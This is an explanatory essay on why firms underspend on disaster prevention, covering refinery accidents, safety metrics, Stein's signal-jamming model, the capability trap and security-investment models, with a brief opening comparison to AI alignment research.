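# Why firms underspend on preventing disasters: aviation, energy, cybersecurity and the comparison with AI alignment

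## What preventive spending is and why its benefit cannot be seen

Preventive spending is money, time or staff that a firm uses mainly to avoid harm. Examples include an airline retraining its pilots in a simulator, a refinery fitting a second liquid-level alarm to a tower, and a bank paying engineers to install security patches. Most of a firm's spending produces something it can count afterwards, such as units sold or hours saved. When preventive spending works, the result is a year without a disaster, which is usually also what firms that neglect prevention get.

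Many people suspect that firms spend too little on prevention because they cannot see its benefit. This is hard to check, because nobody observes the return. A firm can only estimate the averted harm, which is the expected loss that the spending removes. It does this by multiplying the fall in the chance of an accident by what the accident would cost. For example, a sprinkler system that lowers the yearly chance of a $50m warehouse fire from 2% to 1% averts $500,000 a year, although in nearly every year the warehouse does not burn and the sprinklers do nothing. Companies that develop AI systems now face the same difficulty with alignment research, which is work on making those systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Its benefit, too, is largely harm that does not occur.

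Upkeep is often the easiest preventive spending to cut. Postponing upkeep that is due, known as deferred maintenance, improves this year's accounts but leaves the equipment worse. A plant that puts off a shutdown to inspect its pumps sells an extra week of output while the pumps go on wearing. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve their operations. They describe a "grace period" after supervisors defer preventive maintenance, when costs fall and output rises because the machines no longer stop for service. Lower yields and extra downtime come only later. The same article is the source of the capability trap, a cycle in which cutting upkeep to meet today's targets causes failures that leave still less time for upkeep. In an ordinary factory, the grace period ends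 in visible breakdowns. When the feared failure is an explosion that might come once in a century, the grace period can easily outlast the career of the manager who made the cut.

Worn equipment and slack practice may still give some warning of an accident. A precursor is a near miss or small failure that shows a larger accident has become more likely. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that the vent stack involved had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in the years before, and that the refinery's owners had investigated none of them. Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety norm because nothing has yet gone wrong. At the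 same unit, the liquid in a tower had reached a high level during most start-ups, and operators had come to believe that they could alter or ignore the start-up procedure.

The explosion also damaged houses up to three-quarters of a mile away, and a shelter order kept 43,000 people indoors. Those costs are an externality, which is a cost of a firm's decision that falls on people who had no part in it.

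### A worked example

Suppose that a safety programme costs $10m a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $3bn accident from 1% to 0.5%. The averted harm is

(0.01 − 0.005) × $3bn = $15m a year,

so the programme is worth funding, with $5m a year to spare. Now suppose that five years pass without an accident. If each year's risk is independent of the last, the chance of such a clean record is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, without the programme, and 0.995⁵, or 97.5%, with it.

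Those two numbers are so close that the clean record is almost no evidence of whether the programme works. An observer might start out giving even odds that the programme has halved the risk or done nothing. After five clean years, the observer's confidence that it has halved the risk should rise from 50% to about 50.6%. It would take about 218 accident-free years for the clean record alone to raise the odds to three to one in the programme's favour. An accident would be stronger evidence, since it is about twice as likely if the programme does nothing, but it would hardly settle the matter. A firm whose programme works exactly as designed still has a 2.5% chance of an accident within five years.

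A manager who scraps the programme is certain to save $50m over those five years. The expected cost of scrapping it is $75m, but there is a 95.1% chance that none of that cost appears during that time. Anyone who judges the manager by the accounts will most likely see a $50m improvement and no offsetting loss.

If the firm bears only half the loss instead of all of it, with neighbours, customers or taxpayers bearing the rest, the programme averts only $7.5m a year of the firm's own expected loss but still costs $10m. The firm now gains $2.5m a year by cutting the programme, and outsiders lose $7.5m. With these numbers, the firm has reason to pay for the programme only if it expects to bear more than two-thirds of the loss. The managers are not making a mistake, and they would still cut the programme if they had perfect information about its effect.

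### Seeing the benefit in larger numbers

The five-year record shows little because it covers only one plant. Across a hundred such plants, we would expect five accidents in five years without the programme and two or three with it, a difference that a regulator might notice. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, calls this a zoom effect: an industry or a very large company may have enough deaths to yield a meaningful rate, while a single site can go many years without a death.

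Even a whole airline can have too few accidents for its accident rate to show how safe it is. In *Aviation Safety* (1988), the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, looked for a way to tell travellers how safe individual airlines were. The accident rate worked well for the industry as a whole and showed a long decline. But similar airlines had so few accidents that their rates showed no statistically significant differences. The GAO then examined other measures and found none usable at the time. Federal inspection results looked the most promising, but inspectors had no standard procedures, so results could not be compared between airlines. Records of near misses were patchy, and nobody had established that they tracked safety.

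For a single site, Hopkins recommends counting precursors that happen often enough to give a rate. If a plant has 40 leaks a year and a programme halves them, the drop will be visible in one year's figures. But the firm still has to assume that fewer leaks mean fewer explosions. A programme might stop small leaks from worn seals and do nothing about the rare sequence of errors that overfills a tower. What the firm counts also matters. The share of safety tests that staff complete on time measures effort, and Hopkins points out that a site could do every test on schedule and find that much of the equipment fails. Some warnings are too unusual to count, such as the episode of cold temperatures at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia before the explosion there.

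### Process safety and personal safety

Many firms did have a safety figure that changed from year to year, usually an injury rate, but it measured personal safety, which is the prevention of frequent small injuries such as falls and cuts. It did not measure process safety, which is the prevention of rare large accidents such as explosions and blowouts. Personal safety requires guard rails, gloves and careful driving, while process safety requires pressure relief, corrosion inspection and working alarms.

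Most injuries come from everyday hazards, so an injury rate mainly reflects how well a firm handles those. If a plant has 2,000 workers and one recorded injury per 100 workers a year, it records about 20 injuries in a year without an explosion, whether the chance of an explosion was 1% or 0.5%. Hopkins notes that nobody in the airline industry would use the rate of staff injuries to judge the risk of a crash. On his account, Longford had an impeccable injury rate while it was managing its major hazards poorly. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007), written by a panel that BP set up after the Texas City explosion, says that BP wrongly took improving injury rates at its five US refineries as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

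Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*, found only weak evidence that chemical facilities with good everyday safety have fewer major accidents. They matched injury reports with major-accident reports for 1,086 US facilities over 1996–2000 and adjusted for the quantity and danger of the chemicals on site. A link is plausible, since a firm that is disciplined about ladders may be disciplined about relief valves when the same managers and habits govern both. Five years is a short window for rare events, so the study cannot rule out a modest link, but it gives firms little reason to treat a low injury rate as reassurance about explosions.

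The standard US injury rate, the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), is unreliable even as a measure of worker safety. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analysed 17 years of injury data covering more than three trillion worker hours. They found that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random and that the rate has no discernible association with deaths.

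Firms relied on injury rates partly because the rates respond to safety work, and lowering them saves money that a manager can point to. Elliott and colleagues observe that fewer injuries lead fairly quickly to lower workers' compensation costs, whereas the savings from avoiding process accidents are less tangible, less predictable and slower to arrive. They suggest that this may weaken managers' motivation, which is plausible, although they did not test this with their data. The oil industry has since developed better measures. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in 2025, describes a standard that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, first issued in 2010. It sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers, two suitable for nationwide public reporting and two for use inside a facility. Firms that apply the standard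 can see more of what their process-safety spending achieves, at least in its effect on the precursors of accidents.

### Four explanations of low spending

There are four explanations for why a firm has spent little on prevention. Small changes to the worked example can produce each of them.

Under *unseen benefit*, the managers have the odds roughly right and the firm would bear the loss, but whoever sets their pay or budget sees the $10m cost and cannot see the $15m return. (Economists model one form of this as signal-jamming, in which a manager secretly acts to make current results look better, and observers expect this but cannot see it.) Under *loss borne by others*, the firm calculates its own losses correctly but leaves out those that would fall on neighbours or customers. Under *misjudged risk*, the firm's calculation is wrong. For example, managers who believe the yearly chance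 of the accident is 0.5%, and that the programme would halve it, will value the programme at $7.5m and drop it.

A well-informed firm that bears half the loss also values the programme at $7.5m, so we cannot tell from the budget alone whether it reflects an externality or an error.

The last explanation is *adequate spending*, meaning the firm was already spending enough. If the programme had cost $20m a year, dropping it would have been the right decision for the firm and for everyone else, and the accident might still have happened. People resist this explanation after a disaster, sometimes rightly, but an accident alone does not show that the firm spent too little.

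Other evidence can separate the four. In its pure form, each explanation predicts something like the following.

| Evidence | Unseen benefit | Loss borne by others | Misjudged risk | Adequate spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal warnings | Managers understood them and put this year's results first | Managers understood them and weighed only the firm's share | Warnings were absent, disbelieved or stuck lower down | Warnings pointed to a risk that was small or already in hand |
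| Who paid afterwards | Mostly the firm | Largely outsiders | Mostly the firm | Either |
| What managers believed about the odds | Roughly right | Roughly right | Too low | Roughly right |
| What the remedy cost | Less than the firm's own averted loss | More than the firm's own averted loss, less than everyone's | Less than the firm's averted loss at the true odds, more at the odds managers believed | More than everyone's averted loss |

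Real cases are harder to interpret, because a warning somewhere in a company doesn't prove that the people who set the budget believed it, or even read it. Baker and colleagues found that BP combined its safety data as they moved up the hierarchy, so formal reports to the head of refining and marketing no longer showed individual refineries separately. Who paid afterwards also only roughly indicates who the firm *expected* to pay when it set the budget, and the fine may be a small part of the total. After Texas City, BP paid a $21m fine, while the CSB put the financial losses above $1.5bn, so who bore the losses depends almost entirely on how the firm, its insurers and outsiders shared the rest.

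The cost of the remedy is the easiest of these figures to misuse. Investigators know which valve failed and can price a better one, often at a trivial sum. But the firm had a long list of things that might fail before the accident, so the fair comparison is with the cost of fixing everything on the list that looked equally serious. The explanations can also combine. After enough quiet years, a manager who gets no credit for prevention may come to believe that the risk was never large.

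Formal models, official investigations and statistical studies each supply part of the evidence. A model specifies what managers know, what investors see and who bears the loss, and derives when cutting prevention pays. It can prove that competent, well-informed people would underspend under those conditions, but it cannot show how common the conditions are. Official investigations give the best evidence of what managers knew and believed, because investigators read internal documents and interview staff, but their remits limit what they can conclude. BP's panel, for example, was told not to assign blame for past events, and Baker and colleagues reported having too little information to conclude whether the company had ever intentionally withheld safety money to save costs. Investigations also start from disasters, so they leave out firms that cut prevention just as much and had no accident.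 Statistical studies can include those firms and test whether safety worsens on average when money is short, but they seldom observe what anyone believed, and they are limited by the same scarcity of accidents that thwarted the GAO.

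## Models in which managers cut prevention that others cannot observe

Investors know that a manager can raise this year's profit by putting off upkeep. Stein (1989), *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed in a model that managers do this even when investors allow for exactly the right amount of manipulation, and that they do more of it the more they care about today's share price. The economist Michael Jensen had argued in 1986 that short-sighted management is a problem mainly where managers care too little about the share price. His reasoning was roughly that investors will discount the inflated profit, so a manager who cares about the share price has nothing to gain by inflating it.

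### Signal-jamming

Investors in Stein's model use current earnings to forecast later ones, because a firm that earns more today will usually earn more tomorrow. But they cannot tell how much of a firm's running costs were investments. A manager can therefore raise this year's earnings by skipping investments that would have added more than their cost to next year's. Stein's examples of such investments are extra customer service and temporarily low prices that win market share. He does not discuss safety, but firms often count maintenance, crew training and alarm testing as running costs too, and outsiders can mistake a cut in them for efficiency.

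The one-period illustration that follows is not in Stein's article. It simplifies his model and applies it to prevention.

A firm has an underlying profitability x and spends z on prevention. Investors see only its earnings, y = x − z. The expected future loss from accidents, D(z), falls as z rises. Investors expect the firm to spend z\*, so they add that to earnings and estimate profitability as y + z\*. Each dollar of estimated profitability adds k dollars to the firm's market value, since investors expect some of it to recur. The manager puts weight a on the market value and 1 − a on the firm's true value, perhaps because the manager plans to sell some shares soon and keep the rest.

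One more dollar of prevention lowers earnings by a dollar. Investors cannot see where the dollar went, so their expectation z\* stays put and the share price falls by k. The firm's true value changes by −D′(z) − 1, which is the loss averted minus the dollar spent. The manager stops adding prevention when the two effects balance:

ak = (1 − a)(−D′(z) − 1), which rearranges to −D′(z) = 1 + ak/(1 − a).

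An owner who puts no weight on the share price (a = 0) spends until the last dollar averts exactly one dollar of loss. With a = 0.2 and k = 4, the right-hand side is 2, so the manager funds only prevention that averts at least $2 of loss for each $1 spent. The $10m safety programme in the earlier example averts $15m a year, or $1.50 per dollar, so the manager drops it. With k = 4, the manager would keep it only if a were below one-ninth.

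The same programme shows why investors are not fooled. Suppose underlying profitability is $100m. The firm then reports $90m if it keeps the programme and $100m if it cuts it. The table gives the profitability investors would infer.

| | Manager keeps the programme | Manager cuts the programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors expect it to stay | $100m | $110m |
| Investors expect a cut | $90m | $100m |

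In either row, cutting the programme raises investors' estimate by $10m and the share price by $40m. The manager gives the share price a weight of 0.2, so this gain counts as $8m. Cutting also lowers the firm's true value by $5m, which counts as $4m at a weight of 0.8. The manager therefore cuts regardless of what investors expect. Investors can work this out, so the outcome is the bottom right-hand cell, where their estimate is correct and they have marked the shares down for the extra accident risk. The firm is $5m worse off than if the manager had kept the programme, even though nobody has been deceived. If the manager kept it when investors expected a cut, the firm would report $90m and investors would think the business weaker than it is. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would prefer the top left-hand cell, but the manager cannot prove that the money went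 on prevention.

Stein's full model covers many years and supplies a value for k. Earnings have a lasting component, which drifts at random, and a one-off component, which disappears after a year. When investors forecast later earnings they put a weight w on the latest figure, so a surprise dollar raises the price by w/r, where r is the discount rate. The weight depends on s, the variance of the lasting shocks divided by the variance of the one-off shocks:

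w = √(s + s²/4) − s/2.

At a discount rate of 10%, k = 4 requires w = 0.4, which the formula gives when the one-off shocks have 3.75 times the variance of the lasting ones. So fairly noisy earnings are enough to produce the result. Stein's manager also collects all of this year's dividend before selling any shares, which makes the manager favour the present slightly more. With the same numbers, Stein's condition requires $2.25 of discounted future earnings for each dollar, compared with $2 in the simplified version.

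The model suggests which firms are likely to cut prevention most. Managers put more weight on the share price when the firm faces a takeover threat, when it needs to sell new shares, and when their pay depends on the price. The multiplier k is large where current earnings predict later ones well, as in a mature business. At a start-up whose future depends on a product it has not yet developed, this year's earnings are a poor guide to later ones, so the manager gains little by inflating them.

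What investors can see also matters. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* describes the benchmark case of a perfect market, in which even shareholders who hold their shares briefly gain from a long-term investment in modernisation, because the share price rises before the investment pays off. Stein treats a new factory as safe from cuts for much the same reason, since outsiders can identify the spending. By this reasoning, a refinery under pressure would go ahead with a new processing unit but cut the hours its technicians spend calibrating the alarms.

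Share prices generally rise when firms announce investments, and Jensen took this to mean that managers have no reason to underinvest. Stein replied that his own model predicts the same rise. A manager who demands $2 back for each $1 invested announces only projects expected to return that much, so each announcement is better news than it would be from a manager who demands only $1. Likewise, if a firm's shares rose on news of a safety programme, that would not show that the firm spends enough on safety.

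Stein offers only limited evidence for his model. In 1980 the semiconductor maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to finance small technology firms. These firms' losses did not at first appear in Analog's income statement, but a change in accounting standards required Analog to include them from 1985. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7m in 1984 to $4.5m in 1986, then rose to $6.1m in 1987. This fits the model only loosely, because investors could see the venture expenses, which Analog reported separately, and because Analog's in-house research kept growing even though it also reduced earnings.

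The main rival view is that pressure from investors reduces waste. After a leveraged buyout, a purchase funded largely with borrowed money, a firm tends to cut both running costs and investment. Stein accepts that both his theory and Jensen's predict these cuts. Jensen would say that the firm dropped projects that served its managers, while Stein would say that some of what it dropped was worth keeping. When a firm cuts prevention, one cannot tell from spending figures alone whether its remaining spending is adequate or the cuts removed benefits that outsiders could not see.

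### The capability trap

In Repenning and Sterman's capability trap, unlike in Stein's model, managers don't know what they are giving up. The trap does not depend on a share price, only on a production target and a delay between cutting prevention and seeing the effects.

The output of any process depends on how many hours people work and on the process's capability, meaning the usable output per hour of work. Maintenance, training and problem-solving build capability, which erodes without them. When output falls short of the target, managers can push for more hours or for better capability. Overtime raises output immediately but only while it lasts. Time spent on improvement raises the output of every later hour, but only after a delay. Repenning and Sterman put this delay at a few months for machine yield in a job shop and several years or more for something as complex as product development.

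Once people are working through their breaks and evenings, they can find more time for other work only by spending less on upkeep and improvement, which starts two feedback loops.

The *shortcuts* loop acts quickly. People skip upkeep and put the hours into production, and the shortfall closes. The *reinvestment* loop acts slowly and feeds on itself. Skipped upkeep lowers capability and reopens the shortfall, so people skip more. (It can also run the other way, when better capability frees time for further improvement, but in most of the firms that Repenning and Sterman studied it ran downwards.)

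Suppose a team works 40 hours a week and spends eight of them on upkeep, which is just enough to hold capability at 100 units an hour. It makes 3,200 units a week. If it abandons upkeep, it makes 4,000 at first. If capability then falls by 5% a month, weekly output drops below 3,200 during the fifth month. Resuming upkeep at the end of that month would immediately cut output further, from about 3,100 units to under 2,500, so the remedy looks worse than the problem. A supervisor at a car company described team leaders in this position. When told to stop a line that was making 20% garbage, they would answer, "I can't hit my pack count without running like crazy."

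Repenning and Sterman think that managers often learn the wrong lesson from experience. In their example, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker and suspects that the workers are slacking. Under pressure, the workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing and four by dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth and credits all of it to greater effort, which overstates the gain from effort by a factor of three. When capability falls months later, the obvious explanation to the manager is that the workers are slacking again.

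Workers help to perpetuate the mistake. Engineers at one firm called their weekly progress review the "liars' club", because everyone hid defects, hoping that someone else's would be discovered first. When managers do discover the shortcuts, they conclude that they were right to distrust their staff. Firms make matters worse by promoting the people who rescue failing projects. An engineer at a car company told the researchers that nobody gets credit for fixing problems that never happened, and the article takes its title from the remark.

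The chemical company Du Pont found in 1991 that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, per dollar of plant value, than the leaders in its industry, while its plants had 10–15% less uptime. Repenning and Sterman explain how the industry could get into this position after the 1973 oil crisis. A plant has to repair critical equipment when it breaks, so a manager told to cut the maintenance budget cuts planned maintenance, which leads to more repairs and higher costs later. A firm can therefore spend too little on prevention even when its total maintenance budget is the largest in the industry.

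Du Pont's team turned its analysis into a simulation game, which let staff experience years of a plant's decline, or the costly first stage of its recovery, in a few hours. At plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of cumulative operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by 20%. At 23 comparable plants that did not adopt it, the time between failures rose by 5% per doubling, and costs rose by 7%.

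BP's refinery at Lima, Ohio, introduced the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, as the managers had learned to expect. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. The programme cost $320,000 a year, and the reported gain was $43m a year. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery burning off butane, which saved $1.5m a year. Some of the team's members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years.

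These comparisons are not experiments, so the plants that adopted the programme may already have had better managers. The Lima figures also come largely from conference presentations about the programme. Even so, if the returns were anywhere near the reported size, the firm had been losing its own money by spending too little on prevention, so the earlier neglect cannot be explained by losses that fell on others.

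### Why disaster is only occasional

Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014) begin *Making the Numbers?* by asking why many more firms don't get into trouble if managers cut upkeep this readily. They cite a survey in which 78% of executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. Yet most of the large accounting studies they review find that firms that manage their earnings and meet analysts' expectations do better than others.

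Their model again treats capability, C, as something that builds up and wears away. A firm has h hours of effort and puts a share u into generating revenue and the rest into capability. Capability changes at the rate

dC/dt = ρ(1 − u)h − C/τ,

where ρ is the productivity of effort spent on capability and τ is how long capability lasts on average. Revenue depends on capability, on the effort that goes into revenue, and on demand, which is subject to shocks. There is a best long-run split of effort, u\*, and a level of capability, C\*, that goes with it.

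The managers in the model follow a rule of thumb, which Rahmandad and colleagues think more realistic than exact calculation because capability is so hard to measure. Leaving demand shocks aside, the rule reduces to

u = u\* × (C/C\*)^(1 − γ), up to a maximum of 1.

The number γ measures how determined the managers are to keep revenue on target. If γ is below 1, they respond to a fall in capability by putting more effort into rebuilding it. If γ is above 1, they put more effort into revenue instead, which leaves less for capability. The firm then has a tipping point in its level of capability. Above that level, capability still gains more from investment than it loses to wear, and the firm recovers. Below it, capability loses more than it gains, revenue falls further short of the target, and managers shift still more effort to revenue until none is left for capability.

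The tipping point moves closer to C\* as managers become more determined. For an even split, which is the best split in the simulations, solving the equations puts the tipping point at about 38% of C\* when γ is 1.5 and about 72% when γ is 1.75. The firm with the higher γ therefore starts to collapse after losing much less capability.

Rahmandad and colleagues simulated a temporary fall in revenue at a firm with γ = 1.5. After a 25% shock, the firm made up part of the loss by neglecting capability and then recovered. After a 30% shock, it collapsed. Recovering from the smaller shock would not have shown its managers that the larger one would cause collapse. A manager who has come through several downturns by cutting training, and then maintenance, has been rewarded each time without learning where the tipping point lies.

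They then ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of γ and demand volatility. Firms with γ of 1 or less never failed, but most firms with γ above roughly 1.5 failed when demand was volatile. The timing of bad months also mattered. In one pair of runs, the two demand histories had the same average and variance, but the bad months came in long stretches in only one of them. A revenue-focused firm collapsed under that history and did well under the other.

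Among the firms that survived, those most determined to hit their targets had the steadiest revenue, and many had simply enjoyed long spells of good demand. Anyone who studied only the survivors would conclude that aggressive earnings management works. The accounting studies could mislead in the same way if firms that collapse drop out of their samples.

In this model, moderate pressure for short-term results does almost no lasting harm, but somewhat stronger pressure can ruin the firm. Stein, by contrast, predicts that such pressure degrades performance everywhere. The model also implies that firms collapse more often where downturns last longer and where capability wears out faster. Rahmandad and colleagues expect firms to sacrifice less of the future where capability is easier to measure or where managers understand the danger of tipping. They also suggest that bosses can protect capability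 by judging managers partly on things that do not appear in the accounts. They left these ideas for others to test.

### What each model assumes, and what would refute it

The three models make different assumptions about who is in the dark.

| Model | What stays hidden | What managers understand | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stein | Investors cannot see spending on prevention | The full cost of the cut | Firms under more share-price pressure are no less safe than similar firms |
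| Repenning and Sterman | Managers cannot see how much upkeep workers skip | They mistake lost capability for lack of effort | Deferred upkeep leads to no later rise in breakdowns |
| Rahmandad and colleagues | Investors cannot see capability or effort, and managers cannot see the tipping point | A rule of thumb that has worked so far | Harm rises steadily with pressure, without a threshold |

Stein warned that ordinary accounting data would not reveal the behaviour he described, because the items that accounts record most clearly, such as plant and equipment, are the ones managers are least likely to cut. Testing for it requires records that investors do not normally use, such as leak logs, inspection results or accident reports. Researchers could compare listed firms with privately owned ones, or the same firm before and after it has to sell shares, as some statistical studies of financial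 pressure and safety have tried to do. Looking at visible spending would also help, because if a firm under pressure cuts spending on new buildings as sharply as on maintenance, a shortage of cash is the simpler explanation.

The capability trap should also appear in organisations without shares, such as a public hospital or a family firm with demanding targets. If researchers found it only in listed companies, that would favour Stein's account. The trap also implies that when a plant restores its upkeep, costs rise before they fall. This happened at the Lima refinery, but a single case is weak support.

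The tipping-point model is the hardest to refute, because if a study found that pressure did no harm, a defender could reply that the firms were still above the threshold. To rule that out, researchers would have to measure capability separately, for example by counting overdue inspections, and check whether firms with long backlogs fare disproportionately badly when revenue falls.

The capability trap and the tipping-point model may also apply only partly to rare accidents. In both, neglect eventually reduces output, and the lost output leads to further cuts. A worn pump seal fits this pattern because it can stop production as well as start a fire. A broken high-level alarm does not slow production, so it does not lead to further cuts and can go unnoticed for years. Signal-jamming can explain neglect of either part, because it requires only that the manager can save money now, out of investors'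 sight, by accepting a higher expected loss later.

Even a clear finding that financial pressure leads to more accidents would not prove that signal-jamming was the cause. In all three models, the firm bears the whole cost of neglect. But a firm close to bankruptcy may expect its creditors and neighbours to bear much of the loss, and could cut prevention for that reason even if investors could see all its spending on prevention.

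## Models of security spending when others bear part of the loss

Even a well-informed firm may spend too little on prevention when others bear part of the loss, as the example of the $10m safety programme showed. Economists have modelled this in most detail for computer security. A company that loses its customers' records pays for the clean-up and loses some business, while the customers deal with the fraud. The standard model begins with a firm that counts only its own losses.

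### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a body of information, such as a customer list or a website. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds nothing to its existing defences. The potential loss L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. If the firm spends z on extra security, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to minimise

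S(z, v)L + z.

Each dollar spent lowers S by less than the one before, and no finite amount brings it to zero. The firm therefore stops spending when the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Suppose that an attack is certain, that v = 0.6 and L = $10m, and that S = v/(bz + 1), which is one of the forms Gordon and Loeb study. Let b be 0.000002 per dollar, so that the first $500,000 halves the vulnerability. With no extra spending the firm expects to lose vL = $6m. Setting the derivative of its total cost to zero gives

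bz + 1 = √(bvL) = √12 ≈ 3.46, so z ≈ $1.23m.

This spending cuts the chance of a breach from 60% to about 17%, and the firm's total expected cost, including the spending, from $6m to $2.96m. The firm accepts the remaining 17% because reducing the risk further would cost more than it saved. In this model, then, firms that spend exactly the right amount will still have breaches. That makes the survey at the start of Gordon and Loeb's article, in which 91% of respondents had detected a breach in the past year, weak evidence for their inference that many firms underinvest.

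The firm in the example spends 20.5% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad classes of S, the best spending is less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. The classes are S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with β at least 1, and S = v^(αz + 1). When β = 1 in the first class, as in the example, the limit is 25%.

They left open whether the rule holds more widely. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) credits Baryshnikov and Lelarge with independently proving that the rule holds whenever S is log-convex in z, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining vulnerability than the dollar before. This condition is stricter than ordinary diminishing returns, under which each extra dollar need only remove fewer percentage points than the dollar before.

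A short argument shows why log-convexity is enough. Let f be the fraction of the original vulnerability that remains at the best level of spending. The last dollar lowers S by 1/L, which is a proportion 1/(fvL) of what remains. No earlier dollar removed a smaller proportion, so z dollars must have lowered the logarithm of S by at least z/(fvL). The logarithm has fallen by ln(1/f) in total, and therefore

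z ≤ vL × f ln(1/f).

The term f ln(1/f) is never larger than 1/e, the value it takes when f = 1/e.

The rule can fail when initial spending reduces risk only slightly and further spending reduces it more. Hausken found violations with functions of this kind, and Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, acknowledge further exceptions found by Willemson. Large indivisible purchases can also break the rule. Suppose the only defence available costs $4m and cuts the chance of a breach from 60% to 10%, reducing the expected loss by $5m. The firm should buy it, even though it costs 67% of the original expected loss. Much safety equipment, such as a refinery's relief system, is similarly indivisible.

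Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses. They assume the firm is indifferent between a certain loss of $1m and a 10% chance of losing $10m, and accept that this is unrealistic for immense losses. A firm that dislikes risk would spend more. So the 37% figure is a ceiling for moderate losses under particular conditions, and a budget below it may still be too small.

Another of their results makes it harder to tell whether a firm spent enough. In the second class of S, very exposed information is so expensive to protect that the best amount to spend rises with vulnerability and then falls. With α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, the firm should spend nothing when v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Their example of such information is news that a firm is trying to sell one of its businesses, which can leak from too many places for monitoring to do much good. An investigator who finds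 that a firm neglected its most vulnerable system therefore has to ask how much protecting it would have helped.

### When outsiders lose as well

Now suppose a breach also costs outsiders $10m, on top of the firm's own $10m. The firm still spends $1.23m, because its own loss is the same. To find the spending that is best for everyone, we replace L with the total loss of $20m. This changes √12 to √24 and gives z ≈ $1.95m, 58% more than the firm spends.

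Raising its spending to that level would cost the firm $717,000 and save it $507,000 in expected losses, leaving it $210,000 worse off. Outsiders would gain $507,000, so the firm's choice wastes about $297,000 overall.

The next table gives the result for larger losses to outsiders.

| Loss to outsiders | Best spending for everyone | Chance of a breach at that spending | Overall waste if the firm spends $1.23m |
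| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1.23m | 17.3% | None |
| $10m | $1.95m | 12.2% | $0.30m |
| $30m | $2.96m | 8.7% | $1.73m |
| $90m | $4.98m | 5.5% | $8.10m |

Security spending has diminishing returns, so the best level of spending grows more slowly than the loss. When outsiders bear nine-tenths of the loss, the total loss is ten times the firm's share, but the best level of spending is only about four times what the firm chooses. The waste from underspending grows much faster than the gap between the two spending levels.

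In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and colleagues added externalities to the general model. Their version, as Gordon, Loeb and Zhou explain, splits the total loss into the firm's private loss and the loss to other organisations and individuals, and applies the 1/e ceiling to the sum. In the worked example, this raises the ceiling from $2.2m to $4.4m.

The ceiling limits total spending but is a poor guide to the size of the shortfall, which can be severe for information that is already fairly safe. With a vulnerability of 5% and the other numbers unchanged, the firm's best spending is zero, since even the first dollar averts no more than a dollar of its own loss. If outsiders lose another $10m, the best spending for the firm and outsiders combined is about $207,000. An externality can therefore explain why a firm spends nothing to reduce a risk, as well as why it spends somewhat too little.

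### When one firm's security depends on another's

In the examples so far, the firm's spending protects outsiders, but the outsiders' behaviour does not affect the firm. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied firms that endanger one another. Their main case is an airline deciding whether to screen baggage when some bags arrive unchecked from other airlines.

Kunreuther and Heal model two identical airlines. An airline that does not screen bags has a probability p of losing a plane to a bomb in a bag it checked in itself. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a probability q of receiving a bomb from that airline. Screening costs c and removes only the danger from the airline's own bags. Kunreuther and Heal use p = 0.2, q = 0.1, a loss of 1,000 and c = 185. If we read the loss and c as thousands of dollars, one airline's expected costs are as follows.

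| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This airline screens | $185,000 | $285,000 |
| This airline does not screen | $200,000 | $280,000 |

An airline saves $15,000 by screening its bags if the other airline also screens, but screening leaves it $5,000 worse off if the other doesn't. The value of screening falls from $200,000 to $180,000 in the second case because screening its own bags gains the airline nothing when a bag transferred from the other airline would have destroyed the plane anyway.

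The airlines may therefore end up both screening or both not screening, and in either case neither has reason to change on its own. If neither screens, each expects to lose $95,000 more than if both did. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would refuse to screen whatever the other did, even though both would be better off if both screened. That would happen here if screening cost $220,000. At $185,000, each airline mainly needs assurance that the other will screen. A fine of just over $5,000 for not screening would make each airline screen whatever the other did, so neither would pay it. A trade association could achieve the same by having its members refuse bags from airlines that do not screen.

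The problem is much worse on computer networks. If none of ten airlines screens, screening is still worth up to about $181,000 to any one of them, because a bomb can destroy only one plane. But a virus can spread from one machine to all the others, so with the same probabilities and ten unprotected computers, protecting one is worth no more than about $77,000 to its owner. With fifty computers the figure is about $1,100, and it falls towards zero as the network grows. This assumes that protecting a machine does nothing against an attack arriving from inside the network. Firms can weaken the effect by dividing their networks into separate segments.

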